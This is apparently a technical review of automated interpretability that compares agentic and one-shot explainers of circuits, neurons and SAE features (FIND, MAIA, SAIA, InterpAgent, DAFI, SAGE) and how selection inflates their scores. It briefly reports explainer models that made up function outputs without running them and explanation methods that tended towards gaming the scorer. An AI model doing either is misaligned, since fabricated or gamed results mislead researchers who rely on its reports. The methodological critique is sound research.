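The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret, because Claude may have been filling in the answers from memory, or the real pattern may still have been visible through the noise. In the prompt where head 9.9 puts 0.87 of its attention on "Ryan", for example, "Ryan" keeps 0.4 × 0.87 = 0.35 at α = 0.6, while the shuffled copy of the peak adds 0.52 to a random token. On that prompt alone, the false peak looks more important. But if the shuffling differs between prompts, the false peak moves while the recipient's name gets at least 0.35 every time. A careful reader could then work out the head's role from several such prompts without having heard of the circuit.

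The test also can't rule out that the evidence reminds Claude of what it already knows about the circuit. Strong attention to the recipient's name might be enough for Claude to recognise a name mover, and memory could then supply the rest of the description. Heavy noise would hide that clue too, so this could also explain the drop in accuracy. Shuffled results can also mislead a model that knows the right answer, since the agent was told to base its conclusions only on the experiments. The same test could be run on a circuit that Claude can't know. If accuracy began to fall at a lower noise level there, that would be some evidence that Claude relied on memory for the indirect-object circuit.

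In the noise test, the agent and the one-shot system began to fail at about the same noise level. The agent should have tolerated more noise, because it can repeat an experiment with new prompts when it gets a strange result, while the one-shot system has to work with what it receives.

### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues also devised a score that doesn't need the experts' accounts. It tests the groups each system formed, on the principle that two heads with the same function should be interchangeable.

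An attention head has two sets of weights. The KQ weights determine which tokens it attends to, and the OV weights determine what it copies from them. For every pair of heads in a circuit, the researchers exchanged each set of weights in turn and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed over 40 prompts. Their measure of change was the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The distance between two heads is

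distance = ½(√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

A silhouette score then shows how well the groups fit these distances. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group, and let b be its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

For example, a head with a = 0.2 and b = 0.3 scores 0.33. If the two distances were swapped, it would score −0.33, which suggests it belongs in the other group. The table gives the average over all heads. For the two systems, the spread between runs was 0.05 to 0.17 on the first four tasks and 0.02 on entity tracking.

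| Task | Random groups | Experts | Agent, mean | One-shot, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The greater-than task is missing, probably because the experts put all of its attention heads in one group, which leaves no other group to compare them with.

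The agent had the higher mean score on two tasks and the one-shot system on three. Across all five, the agent averaged −0.01 and the one-shot system −0.03. Most of the gaps were small compared with the spread between runs. The clearest exception was entity tracking, where the one-shot system did slightly better and both scored far below the experts. Claude hadn't memorised that circuit, so memory can't easily explain why the agent didn't do better there.

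On the acronym task, both systems averaged about zero, but the best run of each scored 0.30, almost twice the experts' 0.16. Scores varied far more between runs of the same system than between the two systems.

The swap score also has weaknesses. It measures only how heads are grouped, so an agent could write better descriptions without raising its score. Two heads that hardly affect the output will also seem interchangeable, even if they do different things, because swapping them changes very little. On four tasks, the score rose with agreement with the experts' groups (rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.74), but on the Pythia circuit the correlation was only 0.03. Haklay and colleagues call the score a proof of concept. Still, it avoids the faults in the answer key, and it doesn't show a consistent advantage for the agent either.

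### When standard experiments are enough

A simpler explanation for the tie is that the researchers had already chosen good experiments. Attention patterns, the logit lens and patching are the usual tools for this kind of circuit, and experts used closely related methods to find the published roles. Once Claude has those results, further experiments may rarely change its answer. The first hypothesis about head 9.9 fits this explanation.

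Fixed pipelines also do well on the related task of annotating attribution graphs. These graphs show which features influenced one another on the way to a particular output. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave a language model the descriptions of the features in a graph and asked it to group them. By automated measures, the groups were as interpretable as those made by human annotators. On two-step questions about capitals, the pipeline found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. *ADAG* (2026) describes a more elaborate pipeline that groups features by their patterns of influence, then uses a language model to interpret the groups and check the interpretations. Neither result compares a pipeline with an agent, but both suggest that a model can explain much of a circuit from evidence it did not collect.

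### What would have shown an advantage

An advantage would be easiest to see on circuits that the explainer can't remember. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small transformers trained to carry out known programs and left out the indirect-object task because of memorisation. Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a role for it and tests the proposal with an intervention, revising it up to twice if the test fails. When the researchers removed the testing stage and kept the first hypothesis, HyVE identified the circuit's overall task less often with all four explainer models. The drop ranged from one to 14 percentage points and was largest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which fell from 83% to 69%. Scores for descriptions of single components fell by one to seven points.

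Testing therefore seems to help when the explainer doesn't already remember the answer. But the version without tests also lost all the evidence from interventions, which the one-shot system of Haklay and colleagues had. To find out whether choosing the experiments helps, researchers would need to give a one-shot explainer a fixed set of interventions on the same 84 circuits. Khan and colleagues also ran HyVE on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, to see whether the method works on a naturally trained model. Researchers could make the same comparison on that circuit, which the explainers are less likely to remember because it was published after their training data ended.

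Another good test would be to see how well the explanations predict a head's behaviour on new sentences, which requires no answer key. The agent's explanation of head 9.9 implies that the head stops finding the recipient when the giver and receiver aren't human, while the experts' description gives no such limit. Researchers could write new sentences about sports teams or pets, have a separate model predict the head's attention from each explanation, and compare the predictions with the measured attention. If the agent learned something from its experiments that the standard results don't show, its explanations should predict the head's behaviour better on these sentences.

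## Do agents find the right answer when it is known in advance?

Nobody designed the circuits that Haklay and colleagues studied, so the reference answers they used were doubtful. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a component themselves and asking an agent and a one-shot explainer to describe it.

In tests of this kind, agents do well when they start from inputs that activate the component and much worse when they have to find such inputs themselves. In the best-controlled comparison, from 2023, GPT-4 had the same starting examples whether or not it ran experiments. Running experiments greatly improved its descriptions of components that apply a rule, such as matching a country to its capital, but made no difference to its average score on components that detect a concept.

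### What a planted answer fixes, and what it costs

Detection, generative accuracy and similar scores each penalize some kind of error too lightly, whereas a planted answer lets researchers compare an explanation directly with the truth. It also rules out the possibility that a low score is due to the feature having no simple description.

A judge still has to decide whether "vehicles that travel on land" is close enough to "road transport". The planted component may also not do exactly what its designers intended.

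The main drawback of planting known answers is that the tests are less realistic. Designers choose concepts that have names, which makes the answers easier for a language model to guess. They can also plant only concepts that their tools can recognise. For example, the MAIA paper, which describes an agent for image models, used an object detector to build its artificial neurons, so it had to leave out neurons that detect edges or the wheel-and-spoke shape that flowers share with bicycle wheels.

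### FIND: functions in place of neurons

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) was the first large test of this kind. It contains more than 2,000 small functions that imitate parts of a network. An explainer can run a function on any input but can't look inside it. Of these functions, 1,000 work on numbers, 1,000 work on strings of letters, and 275 work on words and are carried out by a language model, Vicuna-13B.

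Of these 275, 200 are "entity" functions, which imitate a neuron that detects a concept. Vicuna answers 1 if a word is related to the concept and 0 if it isn't, and the function returns

s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that Vicuna gives to the two answers. Sixty of the entity functions respond to either of two concepts, like a polysemantic neuron. The other 75 are "relation" functions, which apply a rule such as country → capital. Fifty of them have an exception, such as returning "undefined" for countries in South America.

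The agent chose words, ran the function on them, read the results and chose more. In one run, GPT-4 began with "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house". Only "car" scored high, at 0.98. GPT-4 then tried other kinds of transport: "bus" scored 0.98, "bicycle" 0.41, "airplane" 0.001 and "boat" 0.0004. After another round with words such as "motorcycle" and "helicopter", it answered that the function detects ground transportation vehicles. The planted concept was road transport. GPT-4 had also tested "train", which scored only 0.13, but its answer didn't exclude trains.

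A judge model scores a description by using it to pick which of three inputs, or input-output pairs, fits the function. The two wrong choices come from other functions, so random guessing succeeds a third of the time. The judge, which Schwettmann and colleagues trained for this task, chose correctly at least 98% of the time when given the true descriptions of entities and relations. Its scores for GPT-4's descriptions agreed closely with people's (rank correlations of about 0.9).

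### Good examples mattered more than experiments

Schwettmann and colleagues compared three methods. In the first, the agent chose every input itself. In the second, a one-shot explainer wrote its description from the function's outputs for ten fixed inputs, two related to the function and eight unrelated. In the third, the agent started with the same ten inputs and then ran its own experiments. The same language model wrote the descriptions for all three.

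| Explainer | Entities: agent alone | Entities: one-shot | Entities: examples, then agent | Relations: agent alone | Relations: one-shot | Relations: examples, then agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Llama-2-70b | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Llama-2-13b | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

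On entities, the one-shot explainer beat the unaided agent by a wide margin with every model. If the judge guesses when a description is useless, GPT-4's score of 0.56 means that its descriptions helped on only about a third of the questions, compared with more than four-fifths for a score of 0.89. According to the paper's introduction, the agent outperformed non-interactive methods, but without examples it did so only on relations, where GPT-4 led by just four points.

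The agents did worse on entities because they searched badly. They tended to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which all score near zero on a function that detects arachnids or *The New York Times*, so they learned very little about what to try next. Starting with two related words solves most of that problem.

Comparing the one-shot explainer with the agent that started with the same ten inputs shows the effect of experiments more clearly. For GPT-4, the experiments added 18 points on relations and none on entities. One likely reason is that two examples are often enough to narrow down a concept but not a rule. For example, "France → Paris" and "Japan → Tokyo" fit both "capital" and "largest city", and testing "Australia" would distinguish them. The judge's questions may also be too easy for a more exact description of a concept to improve the score, since the wrong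 choices are usually unrelated to the concept.

The weaker models gained much less from experiments on relations. GPT-3.5 improved by four points, while the Llama models ranged from a three-point loss to a two-point gain. The Llama models often made up the function's outputs without running it. All of these explainers are now very old, and a current model would probably search better and learn more from each result.

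The one-shot explainer also had unusually good examples. They came from lists that people had written for each function, whereas a pipeline for a real network has to find its examples in a corpus. Atkinson and Feucht describe a similar case with SASC, a method that summarises the short phrases that most activate a text module. SASC recovered 88% of the planted descriptions in one test, but they point out that its phrases came from the same dataset as the planted concepts, which probably made the task easier. It recovered about 67% when the corpus was restricted or when the module's output was very noisy.

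Researchers still normally give the agent examples at the start. *AnyBottle* (2026), for instance, uses a MAIA agent to label visual concepts and puts top activating images in the agent's prompt before it runs any experiments.

### What the FIND agents missed

GPT-4 almost never found the exceptions planted in the relation functions, even though it could test any input. Its description of a rule with an exception was usually very similar to its description of the rule without one. It probably tested too few inputs to find the exception. Missing the exception barely lowered its scores, because only two of the ten test questions for each function came from the part with the exception. GPT-4 scored slightly higher on relations with exceptions than on those without.

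In other cases, the agent ran the right experiment but misread the result. One numeric function stays near 9.7 until the input reaches about 4, drops steeply until about 8, and then stays near 0.7. GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7, but it wrote that the function falls between −6 and 0.

FIND scores numeric answers by running the explainer's code g and comparing it with the true function f:

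error = E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²], for x from −128 to 128

An error below 0.1 counts as a success, so GPT-4's code for this function passes with an error of about 0.04. The error is low because the code differs from the true function over only a small part of the range, but that part contains the function's only interesting feature. Scoring can therefore be too lenient even when the right answer is known.

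Even with this leniency, GPT-4's code succeeded on only 33% of the numeric functions. For the string functions, its code reproduced all the test outputs in 23% of cases, while the judge gave its descriptions in words a score of 0.82. Overall, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

Some of the planted answers were also imperfect. On average, Vicuna's entity functions returned 0.85 for words that people had linked to the concept and 0.08 for unrelated words. But the "hiking" function averaged only 0.38 on words linked to hiking, and the "art" function averaged 0.46 on words unrelated to art. An agent could therefore lose points for accurately describing how these functions behave. Schwettmann and colleagues say FIND tests abilities that are necessary but not sufficient, since it doesn't show whether an explainer can produce useful findings about a real model.

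### MAIA: artificial and real neurons in image models

Several of the same researchers then presented MAIA in 2024. Its explainer is GPT-4V, an early model that could process images. GPT-4V runs experiments by writing short Python programs that call a set of tools. For example, it might generate a picture of a dog in a bow tie, replace the bow tie with a plain shirt, and compare the neuron's activations. For each image, it receives the neuron's activation as a number and a copy of the image with the activating region highlighted. MAIA can also use a new instance of GPT-4V, which isn't given the hypotheses, to describe the highlighted regions. Its developers added this tool to limit confirmation bias.

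The MAIA paper tests the agent against known answers using 85 artificial neurons built from an object detector. Some neurons detect one concept, such as stripes. Some detect either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments, and others detect a concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Each neuron's activation is the detector's confidence that the concept is in the image.

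The one-shot baseline was MILAN, introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). According to *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), MILAN is an image-to-text model that was trained on people's descriptions of 20,000 neurons and describes a neuron from its 15 most activating images. Human experts also described a quarter of the artificial neurons, using the same tools as MAIA. Paid judges then saw the planted answer with two of the descriptions and chose the better match. They preferred MAIA to MILAN 73% of the time, the experts to MILAN 83%, and MAIA to the experts 53%.

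MAIA clearly did better than MILAN, but its experiments may not be the main reason. MAIA's underlying model, GPT-4V, was far more capable than MILAN and might have written better descriptions from the same 15 images. FIND's comparison is fairer in this respect because both methods used the same language model. A version of MAIA that could look only at dataset images is a fairer control than MILAN, and it did somewhat worse than the full system on real neurons.

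The developers also tested MAIA on 100 real neurons from each of three image models. These neurons have no planted answer, so the developers scored each description by how well it predicted activations. For each neuron, GPT-4 wrote prompts for 42 images, using the descriptions from MAIA, MILAN and the experts. A second copy of GPT-4 then chose the seven prompts that fitted each description best and the seven that fitted it worst. The table shows the average activation on images from the best-fitting prompts.

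| Image model | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

For ResNet-152 and CLIP, all three methods had similar averages on the worst-fitting images, so MAIA's descriptions separated the two groups of images better than MILAN's did. In ResNet-152, almost all the gain came from the 30 neurons in the last block of layers, where the average rose from 5.41 to 7.10. The experts described only a quarter of the neurons, so their results are harder to compare with the others.

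Like generative accuracy, this test favours descriptions that are too narrow. MAIA's instructions encourage such descriptions by having it update its hypotheses only when an image activates the neuron more strongly than earlier ones did. In one case, MAIA generated a single underwater image that activated the neuron more strongly than any dataset image, then based its whole description on that image. The test also leaves out the neurons' effects on the model's output, an omission that Atkinson and Feucht criticise.

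### An agent that checks its own answer

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, planted known answers in whole image classifiers instead of single neurons. Each of their 130 classifiers detects an object but also depends on something it shouldn't, such as a beach behind a bird or flowers in a vase. The classifier scores an image with an object detector, then lowers the score if a second detector doesn't find the planted attribute. The size of the reduction sets how strong the dependence is.

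Their agent, SAIA, starts by experimenting much as MAIA does, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the explainer. Once it has an answer, a separate copy of Claude uses it to write prompts for ten images that should score high and ten that should score low. All 20 contain the object, but only the first ten contain the attribute. If the scores of the two groups are too close, SAIA gets the results back and starts another round of experiments. In one run, it first concluded that a teddy-bear detector preferred educational settings, then changed its hypothesis because the highest scores came from images of a child playing with the bear. SAIA can use up to ten rounds but usually stops after two to four.

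Li and colleagues compared SAIA with a MILAN-style one-shot baseline, which saw only the classifier's highest-scoring images. They also compared it with a MAIA-style agent that had the same tools and explainer, and with the best of ten such agents. SAIA's answers correctly predicted whether new images would score high or low more often than the answers of the other three. But SAIA had already revised its answers to do well on its own check, which is nearly the same as this measure.

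In a second test, GPT-4 received the true, planted description and two candidates, and chose the candidate closer to it. When the planted dependence was strong, it chose SAIA's description over each of the three baselines' only 59% to 62% of the time. If GPT-4 picks at random when two candidates are equally good, a rate of 60% could mean that SAIA was better on 20% of the classifiers and tied on the rest.

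SAIA also led the one-shot baseline by about as much as it led the other agents. This suggests that ordinary experimenting did not greatly improve the answers, because if it had, SAIA should have led the MAIA-style agent by clearly less than it led the one-shot baseline. The evidence is only indirect, since GPT-4 never compared the MAIA-style agent with the one-shot baseline.

The planted dependencies also included unusual ones, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when the wearer is a man. SAIA's answers predicted scores less well for these, though they still improved over the rounds. This may be partly due to Claude's expectations and to bias in the image generator. When SAIA asked for "a person wearing a tie", the generator nearly always drew a man. With so few images of women, it is harder to notice that a tie detector depends on the wearer being a man. In a separate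 test, Li and colleagues varied how often the generator drew men. SAIA found the dependence at every setting but needed more rounds when the generator drew mostly men.

### Two attributes at once

Li and colleagues built ten more classifiers that depend on two attributes. Five give a full score only if both attributes are present, and the other five give one if either is present. The researchers ran SAIA and the MAIA-style agent on these classifiers, but not the one-shot baseline. The table shows the number of classifiers for which each agent found neither attribute, one or both.

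| Full score requires | Agent | Neither | One | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes | MAIA-style | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Both attributes | SAIA | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Either attribute | MAIA-style | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Either attribute | SAIA | 3 | 1 | 1 |

SAIA's check works well when the classifier needs both attributes. Suppose a bench detector requires a wooden bench on a beach, and the agent has found only "wooden". Some of the images it expects to score high will show wooden benches in parks, and the agent can tell from their low scores that something is missing.

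When either attribute is enough for a high score, changing one thing at a time can mislead the agent. If it turns a wooden bench on a beach into a metal one, the score stays high because of the beach, so the material seems not to matter. Replacing the beach with a park has no effect either, as long as the bench is wooden. The agent has to remove both attributes at once to see a change. For this detector, SAIA concluded that the classifier preferred "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings".

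Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA probably struggles with these classifiers because it stops once it has found one attribute. That can explain only one of its four failures, because in the other three it found neither attribute. Polysemantic features in language models pose the same problem, but five classifiers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail on them.

### Known answers in trained networks

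FIND's functions and SAIA's classifiers are assembled from other models, so they may be much tidier than anything a network learns. Researchers can instead train a network so that the right answer is known, as Khan and colleagues did with their 84 small transformers.

In a similar test, MAIA's developers trained an image classifier on pictures of four dog breeds, each usually shown against its own kind of background, so the network could learn to recognise the background instead of the dog. The test pictures paired breeds and backgrounds differently. The developers took the 50 most informative neurons from the last layer and asked MAIA which ones responded to a single breed whatever the background. MAIA generated pictures of the breeds in other settings and selected 22 of the neurons.

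A classifier that used only those 22 neurons was right on 83.7% of the test pictures, compared with 73.1% for the original network. A standard statistical method that chose 22 neurons from the same lopsided data reached 75.7%. It reached 86.5% with pictures in which breeds and backgrounds were balanced, but MAIA had no such pictures.

Generated images should be especially useful here, because the lopsided dataset may contain few pictures that show a breed away from its usual background. The developers didn't run a one-shot explainer on these neurons, so it's unclear how many of the 22 it would have found from the top images alone.

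## Do the gains come from experiments or from extra attempts?

An agent that revises an explanation four times has had five attempts. If it keeps the attempt with the highest score, that score will usually be higher than the first, even if the agent learned nothing from its experiments. Most one-shot baselines had a single attempt, so extra attempts alone could explain part of the agents' lead.

The published results for InterpAgent, DAFI and SAGE don't show whether the gains come from experiments or from extra attempts. Simple methods that write many explanations and keep the best one also score very well. There is some evidence that the experiments themselves help, but no project has compared an agent with a one-shot explainer that had the same number of attempts.

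### InterpAgent's four revisions against one first answer

InterpAgent is the test-and-revise system that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built. A language model writes a one-shot label, and the same model then revises it up to four times. After testing each version on texts that should activate the feature and on matched controls, InterpAgent ranks all the versions on seven metrics:

- detection, on five activating and five non-activating texts;
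- fuzzing, on up to five activating texts with some tokens marked;
- a "surprisal" score, which measures how much better the activating texts fit the explanation than the others do, as rated by a language model;
- embedding similarity, which makes the same comparison without a judge;
- the p-value of a t-test comparing activations on the two groups of texts;
- Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' average activations divided by their pooled standard deviation;
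- a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the explanation fits the top examples.

The version with the best average rank wins, so the metrics that guide the revisions also judge them.

Some of the metrics are crude. The fuzzing score, as the paper defines it, is how often the judge accepts one or two randomly marked tokens in each text as the cause of the activation. An explanation so loose that almost any token fits it could therefore score well. The p-value and Cohen's d measure nearly the same thing, so they will usually rank the versions in the same order.

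A revised version ranked first for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But there were four revisions and only one first answer, so a revision would rank first 80% of the time if the ranking were random. The table shows the percentage of features for which each version ranked first.

| Explainer and layer | Features | First answer | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 |
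|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, 17 | 60 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 17 | 200 | 20.5 | 24.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13 | 100 | 21.0 | 27.0 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, 17 | 100 | 34.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, 13 | 1,500 | 39.1 | 9.1 | 17.6 | 16.2 | 18.1 |

With Claude, the five versions won 10, 10, 13, 13 and 14 features, where an even split would be 12 each. Chance could easily produce differences this large, and the same is true for Gemini. With GPT-4o mini, the first answer won far more often than any single revision.

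The 80% figure is only a reference point because the versions are not independent. Each revision builds on earlier ones, so the four are likely to resemble one another. If they were nearly identical, they would win or lose together, and they would win about 50% of the time if they were only as good as the first answer. Gemini's and Claude's revisions may well be somewhat better than their first answers, then, while GPT-4o mini's 63.5% is compatible with no improvement. Revisions could also win often without being better on average if their quality varied more than that of first answers. The win rates also don't measure how large any improvement is.

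One of the paper's examples contains a lot of noise but also a clear improvement. The first label for a Gemma feature described expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting. All four revisions added that the feature responds to informal French. A second one-shot attempt might also have added this, since the French was presumably in the activating examples.

The revisions' scores are much less reassuring. Revisions 1 and 3 both describe informal French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting, with slightly different wording. Revision 1 had a Cohen's d of 2.24 and revision 3 had −0.72, so for revision 3 the controls activated the feature more than the texts that were supposed to. Explanations with practically the same meaning should not score so differently, so the difference probably comes from the texts the model happened to write.

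In another example, the first label, about medical research, ranked above all four revisions, which drifted to pharmacology and geometry and in some cases added Spanish word forms. A different hypothesis, "coding snippets and equations", ranked first. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando reasonably treat this as a sign that the feature is polysemantic, but revising also made the label worse by InterpAgent's own metrics.

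*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) directly tests for part of this noise. A language model writes three paraphrases of each explanation, and the researchers score all four wordings on the same held-out texts. Because the meaning and the texts stay the same, any difference between the scores comes from the wording or the scorer. The paper concludes that pipeline choices dominate the variance in explanation scores. If InterpAgent's four revisions were replaced with four paraphrases of its first answer, the paraphrases' win rate would show how often a revision wins by luck.

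### How keeping the best score inflates it

Suppose an agent writes ten equally good explanations, and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of σ. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 1.5σ above the true value. If the true value is 80% and σ is 5 points, the agent will report nearly 88%. If the winning explanation were tested again, its score would average 80%.

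Candidates usually do differ in quality, so selection also finds better explanations. If true quality varies between candidates with a standard deviation of τ, and both quality and noise follow a normal distribution, the expected gain from keeping the best of N is

gain = c_N · √(τ² + σ²)

where c_N is 1.16 for five candidates, 1.54 for ten and 1.97 for 25. The share of this gain that survives a new test is

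real share = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

When quality and noise vary equally, half of the gain disappears on new texts. The other half is a real improvement, but a one-shot explainer could also get it by answering N times and keeping the best-scoring answer.

Testing a candidate explanation on the subject model is already a simple experiment, even if nobody revises the explanation afterwards. A fair test of agents therefore has to measure whether using the results to write the next explanation works better than writing several explanations at the start and testing them all.

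### DAFI's retries

DAFI repairs an explanation for up to ten rounds and keeps the version that does best on the scores Liu and colleagues report. The table shows input-side results for DAFI and SAGE, in per cent.

| Method | Activation coverage | Boundary rejection | Input score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 84.6 | 72.8 | 78.3 |
| DAFI, before refinement | 83.8 | 80.4 | 82.1 |
| DAFI, after refinement | 91.6 | 91.2 | 91.4 |

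The SAGE comparison and the before-and-after comparison come from separate experiments, but DAFI's final coverage and rejection are identical in both, so the two experiments almost certainly used the same 100 features. If so, the later rounds account for only 9.3 points of DAFI's 13.1-point lead over SAGE.

DAFI's first pass beat SAGE only because it scored higher on boundary rejection. SAGE had slightly higher coverage, which fits its design, since its loop mostly checks whether texts written from a hypothesis activate the feature. DAFI's first pass may also produce several hypotheses and keep one, since the instructions that Liu and colleagues gave Claude Code for running the same pipeline refer to the scores of the "best input hypothesis".

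Each score appears to rest on very few texts. DAFI's coverage and rejection, averaged over 50 features in each layer, are always multiples of 0.004 (1/250), as they would be with five texts per score. With five texts, one lucky result raises a feature's coverage by 20 percentage points.

DAFI's repeated attempts could raise its score through luck alone. Suppose that coverage and rejection are both truly 0.8 for every feature, and that repairs never improve an explanation. DAFI writes five new texts of each kind on each try, and stops when at least four of each behave as predicted, which is its pass mark. About 54% of features would pass on the first try, and nearly all would pass within ten. Among the sets of texts that pass, coverage and rejection would both average 0.89. The Input score would therefore rise from 80% to 89% even though the explanations were no better. The actual rise was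 similar, from 82.1% to 91.4%.

This example shows only what retries could do. Features differ, and new texts alone wouldn't rescue a wrong explanation. DAFI also rewrites its hypotheses between rounds, and some of its repairs are clearly sensible. But as in the example, DAFI reruns the parts that fail and keeps the results of parts that pass, so it retests unlucky failures but not lucky passes. The lower of the two input scores rose for 88 of the 250 features and fell for only one. If DAFI had retested every final explanation on new texts, chance alone would probably have lowered this score for many more.

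Also, 145 of the 250 features needed at most two rounds and only eight reached the limit of ten, so the 1.5σ figure for ten candidates would overstate the inflation for most features. Stopping at the first candidate that passes still favours lucky results, as the example shows, even when it takes only one or two tries.

DAFI's repair rules don't seem to be essential for the gain on the input side. Liu and colleagues also ran the pipeline with Claude Code, which had no such rules. On 25 features, its Input score was 84.0% with a budget that allowed little more than one round, and 94.0% without a limit. That 10-point gain is about the same as DAFI's. This suggests that more rounds matter more than DAFI's particular rules, but it doesn't show that diagnosis was useless, because Claude Code could diagnose failures for itself.

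### SAGE's head start

SAGE has an advantage on generative accuracy because its loop already applies the same kind of test. Han and colleagues use newly written sentences for the final score, so a lucky result inside the loop doesn't count directly towards that score. But if the one-shot explainer wrote four labels and kept the one whose sentences activated the feature most often, it would have the same advantage without revising anything.

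Han and colleagues varied the number of hypotheses SAGE starts with. Its predictive accuracy was 0.648 with five, 0.664 with ten and 0.667 with fifteen. Tripling the number added about 0.02, compared with SAGE's average lead of 0.07 over the one-shot method. This is mild evidence that the number of hypotheses isn't the main reason for that lead. However, the first few extra hypotheses usually help most, and Han and colleagues didn't test the step from one to five.

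### Many attempts without an investigation

Transluce's neuron descriptions, from October 2024, show how much extra attempts can achieve. Choi and colleagues divided their texts into three equal parts. The explainer used examples from the first part to write 25 descriptions per neuron. The researchers then chose the best description using the second part and a simulator they had trained to predict activations from a description. They used the third part to check the chosen description.

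That last step measures how much selection inflated the scores. For 100 random neurons, scores on the second and third parts differed by only 0.04 on average, so most of the benefit of choosing among 25 descriptions was probably real. The simulator compared each description with activations across 25 whole passages, so one lucky text affected the score much less than in DAFI's tests.

An expert also described the same 100 neurons, writing and revising about three descriptions for each. The expert saw the same examples as the explainer and could check the simulator's score after each description. On the final test texts, the best of the 25 automatic descriptions averaged 0.61, and the expert's best averaged 0.55. The simulator may have favoured the automatic descriptions, because Choi and colleagues had trained it on similar ones. With an ordinary Llama model as the simulator, the automatic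 descriptions averaged 0.38 and the expert's 0.34. Many quick attempts did slightly better than a few careful ones, but neither the explainer nor the expert could run experiments on the subject model.

The average best score followed a power law in the number of descriptions, rising quickly at first and then levelling off. Asking the explainer to reason step by step lowered the scores, and Choi and colleagues suspect that the reasoning made the descriptions too similar. An explainer they trained on earlier winning descriptions did as well with 50 attempts as the untrained one did with 150.

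This method cannot do everything an agent can. The simulator scored descriptions on 20 strongly activating passages and five random ones. These passages rarely include near misses, so all 25 descriptions could be too broad without losing points.

Parkhamchuk and Payne found something similar with SAE features, where a simple script that tried several explanation strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both Delphi and their agent. They give no score for the script and don't mention checking the winning explanations on separate texts, so picking the highest scores may have inflated its lead. They also say that everything they tried tended towards gaming the scorer.

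The agent could call the same scorer, so it also had extra attempts, but it sometimes used them to reword a single idea. Rewordings give a selector little to choose from, whereas different strategies can produce explanations that differ in substance. The script's success suggests that varied candidates raised these scores more than the agent's tests did. That success is weak evidence about accuracy, because human experts had scored lower on the same measure for mentioning exceptions.

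The trained explainer from He and colleagues, which moves the selection into training, can make some of the same corrections as SAGE without testing the new feature. For example, Neuronpedia labeled one feature as third-person singular verbs, but texts written from that label didn't activate it. The trained explainer labeled the same feature as the word "Hates" in film titles, which is as narrow as many of the labels SAGE reached by experiment.

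### Evidence that the gains are real

In one of several checks on DAFI's results, Liu and colleagues tried 27 combinations of pass marks for the three parts of an explanation. In every combination, refinement raised the share of features that passed all three parts, by between 6.4 and 72 percentage points. The result therefore doesn't depend on a convenient choice of pass mark, but lucky scores would also raise the share at every pass mark. Each score is based on five texts, so the input pass marks of 0.7 and 0.8 are the same test, since both require four out of five. At 0.9, which requires all five, the share of refined explanations that passed everything fell from 80% to 49.6%. Many explanations had evidently stopped at four out of five, as expected when refinement ends as soon as an explanation reaches the pass mark.

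A second judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, mostly agreed with the first about which output-side and functional explanations passed, which is evidence against bias in the first judge. But both judges saw the same token lists and other evidence, so if a round had produced unusually favorable evidence, both would have scored it too highly. The check also didn't cover the Input score, which depends on measured activations and on the texts a model wrote.

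The results with saved advice are much harder to explain by extra attempts. As advice accumulated, the pass rate on new features rose from 58% to 92%, while the average number of rounds fell from 4.0 to 2.4. If the passes came from retries and luck, fewer rounds should have led to fewer passes.

The advice also helped with a different subject model, Qwen3-1.7B. On 100 features, advice from the Gemma features raised DAFI's Input score from 75.3% to 80.5% and its Output score from 41.7% to 49.0%. DAFI also used slightly fewer rounds with the advice. Both versions kept their best round, so selection should have inflated their scores by a similar amount. DAFI therefore seems to have learned something useful from its earlier investigations.

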